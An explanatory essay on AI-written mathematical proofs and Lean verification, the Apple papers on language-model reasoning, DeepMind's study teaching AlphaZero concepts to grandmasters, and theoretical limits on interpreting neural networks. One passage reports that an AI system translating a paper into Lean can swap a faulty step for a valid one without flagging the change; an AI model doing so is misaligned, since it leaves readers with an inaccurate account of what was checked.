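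The new algorithm reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 4.5 at best, and it won't make phones faster. The constants that the table ignores may be huge, and the model doesn't count the time spent moving data, which is a large part of the running time of real software. Still, the result is a big advance on OpenAI's own result of 6 October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the running time of that earlier algorithm as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, which saves far less than one operation for a million samples.

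Describing one circuit is enough to prove the upper limit. OpenAI's construction starts from the Walsh-Hadamard transform, which for 2²⁰ numbers is a product of 20 simpler operations. If a circuit processes many inputs together, a polynomial whose degree grows only as the square root of the number of operations gives nearly all the results correctly. The circuit then corrects the few wrong results, whose positions are known in advance.

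The lower limit is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every circuit with fewer gates, including designs nobody has thought of. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that n log n gates are necessary, but only for circuits whose constants are at most 1 in absolute value. OpenAI's proof has no such restriction. It shows that a circuit with too few gates could be turned into a table of numbers made of two simple parts. One part has low rank, meaning all its rows are mixtures of a few rows, and the other is mostly zeros. The proof then uses a measure that combines rank with the number of nonzero entries to show that the table for the Fourier transform cannot be split this way.

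### Rules applied to symbols

OpenAI formalised both halves in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary proof skips most of the logical steps because the reader can fill them in.

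LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with about the simplest theorem there is:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The text between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and `rfl` is the proof. It tells Lean to work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and a symbol S for "the next number", so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y). The check then goes like this:

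1. Write 1 + 1 as S(0) + S(0).
2. Apply the second rule to get S(S(0) + 0).
3. Apply the first rule to get S(S(0)), which is 2.

The checker is symbolic in the strictest sense, because it compares symbols and applies rules without using the meaning of a number. Longer proofs use more rules and cite theorems that Lean has already accepted, but a fairly small program called the kernel checks them all in the same way. The check does not depend on whether a proof came from a professor, a lucky guess or a neural network.

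Outsiders know very little about how OpenAI's models find their proofs, so it helps that a machine-checked proof can be verified without that knowledge. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company published results on 372 open problems on 6 October, but released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten. Nobody outside the company could judge the other 362 results by examining the prover.

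### What people still have to check

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how easily the statement can be wrong. Two lines of Lean code define `FermatsLastTheorem` as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, although it would reject any attempt to prove it. The opposite mistake, misstating a hard theorem so that it becomes easy, is more dangerous because Lean will accept a correct proof of the misstated theorem.

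A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the missing condition in seconds, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. Stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no encounter so far with anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Xena also reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

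The Fourier result has fewer problems. According to Maier, the file that states its claims is short and readable, and the definitions of a gate, of a circuit's cost and of the Fourier transform match the paper. The day after the release, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the whole proof in about four hours on a laptop chip. The proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the comparison software correctly rejected the altered version. One corollary in the paper, on multiplying polynomials, isn't in the Lean code.

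A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They found that the Lean proof and the written proof were different arguments. When an AI system translates a paper into Lean, it can replace a faulty step with a valid one without flagging the change, and the code will still compile. The theorem is still proved, but someone who studies the paper to learn why it holds may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

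The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one kind of expression, and the disproof had an error in an expression of that kind. The disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel, because of an unrelated bug.

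Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt independent checking, and knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error the first had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, replied that the false proof had needed a different bug in each of two programs, and that nanoda's had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. De Moura seems right on this point, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

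Lean's developers fixed the kernel within about an hour of receiving a minimal example. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the four extra kernels that came with Lean by October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. The developers then made a second version of con-leche in Rust, because two different compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

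People who check AI proofs without Lean also look for independent opinions. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other language models to find the flaw in a promising argument, then reading the argument critically. The models' objections save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

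### Guessing and checking

A language model picks each token according to probabilities learned from data, while a proof checker's kernel follows rules. This difference does not show that the model only guesses and the kernel does all the reasoning.

An unreliable model can produce a correct proof if a reliable checker tests each step. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With the checker, the model can retry each step that fails, and it needs only about 1,010 attempts at steps in total.

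But the kernel rejects only invalid steps. At almost any point in a proof, countless valid steps lead nowhere, and the kernel accepts those too. The network chooses which valid steps to take, and making that choice well is most of what people mean by being good at mathematics.

Only 42% of the results in the October release came with a complete Lean proof, so the release also shows how well a model can reason without that filter. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn three results by 10 October, and 14 others had needed repairs. Xena attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of those papers had Lean code. Four days is too short for people to find every mistake in hundreds of papers, but a system that only imitated the look of a proof would have done much worse.

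So the model's work comes from statistical learning, and its results largely follow rules. The proof doesn't show whether anything inside the model resembles explicit rules. The small network that adds numbers as on a clock face learned an exact rule, but researchers had to examine its internals to find that out.

### Two papers from Apple

In 2024 and 2025 many people thought the question was settled, and their main evidence came from two papers by researchers at Apple.

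*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. These changes should hardly matter to a model that solves problems by applying rules, but most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed.

In a harder test, the team added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models could not reason logically and instead copied patterns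 of reasoning from their training data.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that the variation between versions was often about what chance would produce. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score will vary by about three points either way from one set of 100 questions to the next. The new versions also tended to have larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, but neither point explains the kiwi result.

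*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and ten need 1,023. Models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty. Accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on hard puzzles, and the reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that difficulty. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

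In his response, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the longest Hanoi solutions would exceed the models' token limit. Models could solve Hanoi with 15 discs when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves. Lawsen had written the response partly as a joke and later acknowledged mistakes in it. The token limit also doesn't explain all the failures, since the 1,023 moves needed for 10 discs, at ten tokens each, would take only about 10,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed.

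Both Apple papers were right that the models of their day made mistakes that no one following a rule would make, but their broad conclusion no longer holds in 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Its title mocks the idea that language models only repeat likely strings of words. Copying is an equally poor explanation for the Fourier lower bound, because no one had a proof to copy. The Apple papers' warning against trusting high scores on familiar questions is still sensible, and the network that first memorised its sums also illustrates it.

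### Readable symbols without understanding

Reading the Riemann proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Each line would make sense as a step, but the reader could still reach the end without knowing why the theorem is true.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a general reason for this in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. A causal diagram or a set of logical rules looks readable because its parts have names such as "rain" and "sprinkler". But the names don't affect the calculation, and the variable called "rain" may have nothing to do with rain. Without the names, a reader has to work out what anonymous symbols represent, which is much the same job as studying a neural network. Xena's faulty statement is a small example, since it is labelled `FermatsLastTheorem` but states something else.

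Wentworth gives a good argument against the idea that symbols explain themselves, but symbolic systems keep one advantage even without their labels. A lemma in Lean has exact boundaries, so anyone can use it or study it separately without worrying that it also serves part of another lemma's function, as people worry about neurons and the connections between them.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that how easy a proof is to understand depends largely on its length when written using ideas that readers already know. A proof is shorter when its writer can cite a known theorem in one line instead of proving it from scratch. It also becomes shorter when somebody notices a recurring pattern and names it, which AI systems may fail to do. Letovsky, whose doctoral research in the 1980s was about how programmers understand code, hopes that software could search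 for shorter versions of a proof.

Hales mentions an AI-written formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that has already been pruned from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But a shorter proof doesn't necessarily explain more. `rfl` is as short as a proof can be, and it may stand for a long calculation that teaches the reader nothing.

Mathematicians who looked at the October proofs had very different experiences. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of one of the theorems in 2016 and had always meant to return to it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the new proof is correct, partly because of the Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. The proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and adds techniques that specialists in other fields probably know. Yuen found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

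Others describe their reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems he would have thought unrelated, so he learned something about his own idea almost at once. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, had not yet studied any solution in detail. He said the quality of the writing varied wildly, and he expected checking and digesting the solutions to take months.

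Mathematicians have long valued insight above results. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by Bill Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." So Letovsky is unfair to mathematicians in treating complaints that AI proofs lack insight as moving the goalposts, as people did after computers learned to play chess.

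Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 October papers, they would find new uses for them, some outside mathematics. People can apply a verified theorem without understanding its proof, but they must understand the proof to see what else the method could do. Aaronson adds that people could also leave that job to AI. Physicists have similar worries about solutions that no one understands.

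Understanding can also come after the check. An OpenAI model working on a famous problem of Paul Erdős showed that n points in a plane can have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than most experts believed. Mathematicians then worked through the proof and published a simpler and somewhat more general version. Checking sometimes came first even before AI wrote proofs. According to slides published by Lean (2026), Johan Commelin led a team that verified a proof by Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about it. The team corrected and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

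### Code that people have no time to read

Programmers face a similar problem with the ordinary source code that language models write. A competent person can follow it, but finding the time to read it is hard.

Suppose a company's developers start using AI and propose twice as many code changes. If reviewers read no faster than before, they must either spend twice as long reading or read half as carefully. Careless reading might not show up in the number of changes the company later reverses, because people reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and they notice fewer problems when they read less.

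With a formal proof, reviewers could read only the statement of what the code is supposed to do. Users of Con-leche, for example, can rely on its consistency proof instead of reading the code that Claude wrote. A proof checker must never accept a contradiction, which is easy to state exactly, but few programs have such a clear purpose. It is much harder to write down what a hospital's booking system must do, and a mistake in that description would pass the checker as easily as the zero in Xena's version of Fermat did.

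## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Teaching can give people the ideas behind a proof, whereas a proof checker can only establish that the theorem is true. We can also test whether the teaching worked, because a student who has grasped an idea should do better on new problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried teaching ideas from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, to four of the best players in the world.

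AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than the best human players. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. Its search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible moves and replies, then picks a move. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the search's choices and its estimates better match the actual results of the games.

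### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for familiar chess concepts in the network's activations. In a 2021 preprint of the study, they explained that this mattered because people will struggle to understand even faithful explanations of strong networks' decisions if those networks use nothing like human concepts.

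The team took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each one. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety. The team then fitted linear probes to every layer of the network at many stages of training.

The probes could read many of these concepts from the trained network with high but imperfect accuracy. They mostly failed on the raw input and on a network with random weights, so training had made the information easier to read. The team also fitted a formula that predicted the network's estimate of the result from the difference between the two sides' pieces. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the formula's weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn.

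Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. The version from step 32,000 had won all 100 of its games against the version from step 16,000, and Kramnik attributed this to a better grasp of what the pieces are worth. He thought later versions improved mainly in king safety. The formulas showed much the same order, with piece values before king safety.

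Much of the network remained unexplained. For most concepts, probe accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the 20 layers, and for some it fell after that. When the team broke the activations into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found something similar in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). Its early layers represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. So human concepts seem to fade in the layers closest to the choice of a move, though they could still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. As with the orbit network, the successful probes also don't show whether AlphaZero uses these concepts.

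AlphaZero also doesn't learn the same thing in every training run. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the remaining two gave a much higher probability to the second reply. A lesson taken from one copy of AlphaZero may therefore be partly specific to that copy.

### Searching for concepts without names

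A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted concepts that people did not have yet. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and searched for such directions in five steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of it preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means that the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. This focused the search on what AlphaZero had learned late in training.

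2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search liked best and several weaker sequences, and recorded the activations at every move.

3. They looked for a list of numbers v, one per neuron, that gives the preferred sequence a higher score than the weaker ones throughout:

   make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and weaker sequences, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

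4. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another network.

5. They kept it only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. At two moments their activations are (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 2) in the preferred sequence, and (1, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) in a weaker one. We require the preferred sequence to score at least 1 higher each time, so that v can't be all zeros. The smallest v that meets this requirement is (0.5, 0, 0), which scores the preferred sequence at 1.5 and 2, and the weaker one at 0.5 and 1. Because we kept v small, the concept involves only one neuron. The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 neurons each.

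The student in step 4 was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that gave the same solutions as the finished version on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. Each puzzle is a position that fits the concept, together with the finished version's solution. The team trained the student on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. In the published examples, 50 passes through a small set of puzzles raised the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

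For step 5, the team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions covered by each set of activations. In one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857. The team then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions of each set, and kept the concept if AlphaZero's directions always gave a smaller error.

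The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000. The novelty test compares games, so it can count an idea as novel even if grandmasters know it but rarely play it. Schut and colleagues also accept that a new concept may be closely related to old ones and differ mainly in the positions where it applies.

One of their puzzles illustrates such a concept. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from another square, so that Black pushes a pawn to drive the bishop away, and then moves it to the same central square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then stands better, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black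 had not pushed the pawn.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. The researchers describe the shared idea as using tactics to reach long-term and defensive goals, but admit that exactly what the two puzzles have in common is perhaps unclear.

### The grandmasters' scores

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, different from those of the others, and worked through three phases:

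- They solved about four puzzles per concept, without help.
- They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and the sequences of moves behind them.
- They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They never named a concept or told the players which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

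| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they nearly doubled their share of correct answers. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

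Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls can't produce one below about 0.3. This makes the result much less certain. A rougher check also leaves some doubt, because if rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would have risen about 5% of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

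The gain is probably real, but its cause is harder to establish. The study had no control group that practiced on other difficult positions and then took the same test. The solutions in the second phase often broke familiar principles, so players could have learned only to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. Their reply is reasonable but does not rule out the possibility.

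The researchers' own experiment with networks gives another reason for caution. Student networks trained on concept puzzles also improved on random positions, so the puzzles taught something more general as well as the concept. The researchers could measure this by training other student networks on random positions, and a similar comparison would have been valuable with the grandmasters.

It is also hard to tell whether the players understood the concepts or just found better moves. Some of their comments suggest understanding, such as one grandmaster's explanation that the quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared the later sacrifice. But a player could explain one position this way without seeing what connects it to the others. In a stricter test, players would sort new positions by concept, or teach the idea to a colleague who had never seen AlphaZero's solutions.

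Teaching may give a grandmaster a skill without the ability to describe it, whereas a circuit diagram may give its reader only a description of what the network does. A grandmaster's improvement on new puzzles also doesn't show that the concept faithfully explains AlphaZero's moves, because the search for concepts only selects directions that correlate with good moves.

### From chess to physics

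Physicists could end up in the same position as the grandmasters. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies the use of AI in physics, says computers will probably soon find solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks.

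Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, is trying to teach people at least some of what networks have learned. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which is what learners can do with help but not yet alone. This concept was one reason for recruiting world champions, who are the people most likely to be able to learn ideas just beyond human chess.

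Chess suits this approach unusually well. Players already learn from puzzles, and AlphaZero can supply a strong move for any position. Players can also use a good move without justifying it to anyone. According to Newsroom America, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with methods they could not fully explain to their peers. A physicist could get better at predicting a network's outputs with practice, but that skill would not be a theory.

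The network that students learn from also has to be right. AlphaZero's moves win games, so a student who copies them learns something useful, but a student who learned to match the orbit network's answers about forces would have learned bad physics.

### No word, too many concepts, or no compact concept

In the Physics World feature *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't understand, or that they could understand but don't. These are different situations, and the chess study helps to separate three obstacles to learning from a network.

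People may have no word for a concept. This is the easiest obstacle to get round, because they can learn the concept from examples instead of a definition, as the grandmasters did. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, and that a truly new one may need a new term. Players could invent a name once enough of them recognised the concept. Until then, one player can teach it to another only through more examples, and neither can be sure that they have learned the same thing.

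There may be too many concepts for people to learn, even if each one is learnable. Schut and colleagues treat the number of independent directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. By that measure, AlphaZero's games contain about 412 more concepts than the grandmasters' games in one layer alone. At the study's rate of three or four per person, it would take more than 100 grandmasters to learn them all. The problem is far larger for language models. If a student spent ten minutes on each of the 30 million features in the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, studying them all would take about 1,700 years of eight-hour days. Krenn's manageable chunks would help most with this problem, because a research team can divide up the work. A chess player can't do this during a game, because one person has to know all the relevant ideas.

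Or there may be no compact concept to learn. Some of the directions the search found applied to only a single position, so learning them would be no better than memorising the answer. A network's skill could consist largely of such special cases, or of thousands of small, unrelated influences. In that case, neither inventing a name nor spending more time would help, because the shortest accurate lesson might be nearly as long as the network itself.

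It is hard to know how much of AlphaZero's skill is like this. Failing to find a compact concept does not prove that none exists, and Schut and colleagues searched only for concepts that form a single direction and involve few neurons. They then taught the grandmasters a few that another network had already learned. The players' success is encouraging for concepts of that kind, but the rest of what AlphaZero learned may be much harder to teach.

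## Whether full understanding is impossible in principle

Part of AlphaZero's skill may have no compact form that people could learn, and some mathematicians and philosophers argue that neural networks in general have limits of this kind. Some of their arguments show only that a question about a network would take too long to answer, while others are meant to show that no short answer exists.

### The cost of finding a circuit

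Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to answer common questions about circuits. A circuit here is any subset of a network's neurons, with all the others switched off. They studied networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons, like the XOR networks. Transformers also contain such layers.

A network of four neurons shows what the questions mean. It combines the XOR network that counts (A and B) with the one that measures a gap (C and D):

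A = ReLU(x1 + x2)

B = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

C = ReLU(x1 − x2)

D = ReLU(x2 − x1)

total = A − 2B + C + D

The network outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so all four outputs are correct.

| Question | Answer for this network | Difficulty in general, for one given input |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest circuit that gives the right answers by itself? | A and B, or C and D | Intractable |
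| What is the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes an answer? | B | Intractable |
| What is the smallest set that shares a neuron with every working circuit? | One neuron from each pair | Intractable |
| Which working circuit has at least one neuron that it needs? | For example A, B and C, which needs B | Tractable |
| Which neurons are active for some inputs and not for others? | B is active only when both inputs are on | Tractable |

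The second answer is misleading. Without B, nothing cancels A when both inputs are on, so the network wrongly outputs "yes". A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would therefore single out B, even though C and D can perform the whole task without it.

A person can check all 16 subsets of four neurons, but the 512 neurons of the network that adds on a clock face have about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the intractable questions are NP-hard, which means no known method can always solve them quickly as the networks grow. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Making the network shallow doesn't help, and neither does looking only for small circuits. Ten neurons can still be chosen from 512 in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways. A fast method can't even guarantee a circuit that is at most ten neurons larger than necessary.

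Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. Anyone can check a circuit proposed for one input by running it, but checking that a circuit works for all inputs is intractable in general. People who worry about what a model will do in untested situations need a circuit that works for all inputs.

The easier questions are still useful. For example, a researcher can switch neurons off one after another until the network's answer changes. The neurons still on just before the change form a working circuit, and the last neuron switched off is one that this circuit needs. For 512 neurons this takes at most 512 runs. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which also removes one part at a time, succeeds because it solves this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits it finds often include parts they don't need, or fail on inputs that weren't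 tested.

A more basic reply is that these theorems are about the worst case, and trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say that the evidence so far is against it. OpenAI's sparse transformers, which came later, are encouraging because they have much smaller circuits than ordinary models, but a small circuit can still be hard to find.

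The theorems also leave open the possibility of understanding a particular network. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the weights were periodic and used a Fourier transform, so they didn't have to search through 10¹⁵⁴ subsets. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as is usually believed, the theorems rule out a fast procedure that finds the best circuit in every network. Researchers can still seek guarantees for the circuits they find, which is the aim of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

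### When several explanations fit

Even unlimited computing power might leave a researcher with more than one explanation of the same network. Some researchers first find a circuit and then work out what it computes. Others start with a possible algorithm and look for a part of the network whose activations match it. Exhaustive searches of very small trained networks show that different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit can have several interpretations, and different algorithms can match the same activations.

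The four-neuron network has two working circuits, one that counts and one that measures a gap. A full account would include both, so they are not competing explanations. Their outputs differ on the input (0.5, 0.5), where the whole network gives the same output as the counting circuit.

Reading a single neuron is less clear-cut. For the four possible inputs, neuron A outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. We can say that it counts the inputs that are on, or that it adds 1 if at least one input is on and another 1 if both are. Both descriptions give the same four numbers, so no experiment on those inputs can show which is right. Here the choice makes little difference, since each description can be translated into the other.

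Explanations are hard to choose between when they make different claims about a network but agree on every test anyone has run. In the dispute over a small network that adds numbers as if on a clock face, this was the case for two years, until someone made a different measurement. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is the only one possible. This doesn't mean that no explanation is true, and biologists and physicists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data.

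### What importance scores cannot guarantee

Many tools score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, without examining the inside of the network. Banks can use these scores to tell people why the bank turned them down for a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that scores from some of the best-known tools, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

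The proof applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their scores. Both properties sound desirable. The proof also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

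Suppose two models score loan applicants using only their income, and a higher score means a better chance of a loan. A third of the applicants earn 20,000 euros, a third earn 40,000 and a third earn 60,000.

| Income | Output of model 1 | Output of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 40,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For someone who earns 40,000, a complete method that uses the average output as its baseline must give income a score of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in both models. The applicant would probably think this means a higher income would help. But earning 60,000 would raise the output to 0.8 in model 1 and lower it to 0.1 in model 2. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the output at 40,000 and the average output.

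Anyone who can run the model can instead test it directly by changing the income to 60,000 and seeing what happens. The theorem is therefore an argument against using a summary for a purpose it was not made for, and it doesn't rule out other ways of learning about the model. It also matters less for very simple models. If people know that the output rises or falls in a straight line with income, they can work out which from the score for anyone whose income isn't average.

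Another theorem shows that no single scoring method can always identify a change that would get a person a different decision and also give stable advice when that person's data changes slightly. The advice has to change abruptly near the point where the best advice switches from "more" to "less".

### Explanations shorter than the network

The most general argument for a limit is that a complete explanation of a model would be as long as the model itself, and so too long to be useful. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) illustrates this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which an empire's cartographers make a map as large as the empire. Later generations find it useless. A useful explanation, like a useful map, has to leave things out. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed the explanation tool LIME, wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful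 "unless it is the complete description of the model itself".

Most files have no exact description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long files. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits, and at most one in 512 of them can have an exact description that is ten or more bits shorter. If a network's weights were like a typical file, and its behaviour depended on every bit of them, any explanation much shorter than the network would get some of the behaviour wrong.

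But trained weights are not a typical file. In a layer of 32 neurons, about 118 bits record only the order of the neurons, which has no effect on the output. The addition network's neurons have about 131,000 weights between them, yet "add the numbers and keep the remainder" gives every answer correctly. This explanation leaves out the exact scores that the network gives to wrong answers, where its noise shows up. So the argument holds for the network's complete numerical behaviour but not for its answers, which are the part most people want to know about.

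The argument also wrongly assumes that a short description is an understandable one. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, so its training program and the random choices made during training determine all of its weights. If engineers had fixed the order of every operation, that program and the starting value for a random number generator would describe the network exactly, and the program is far shorter than the network. But somebody would have to repeat the whole training run to get the network from this description, and a grandmaster would learn nothing from the description about why AlphaZero moves a bishop.

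In practice, it matters what an explanation leaves out and whether its user knows. Demichelis repeats a legend that Alfred Korzybski, who coined the phrase "the map is not the territory", lost soldiers under his command in the First World War to a machine gun that was not on the map. A summary of a language model could describe nearly all of the model's behaviour correctly and still have the same fault, if it omitted a rare but dangerous response.

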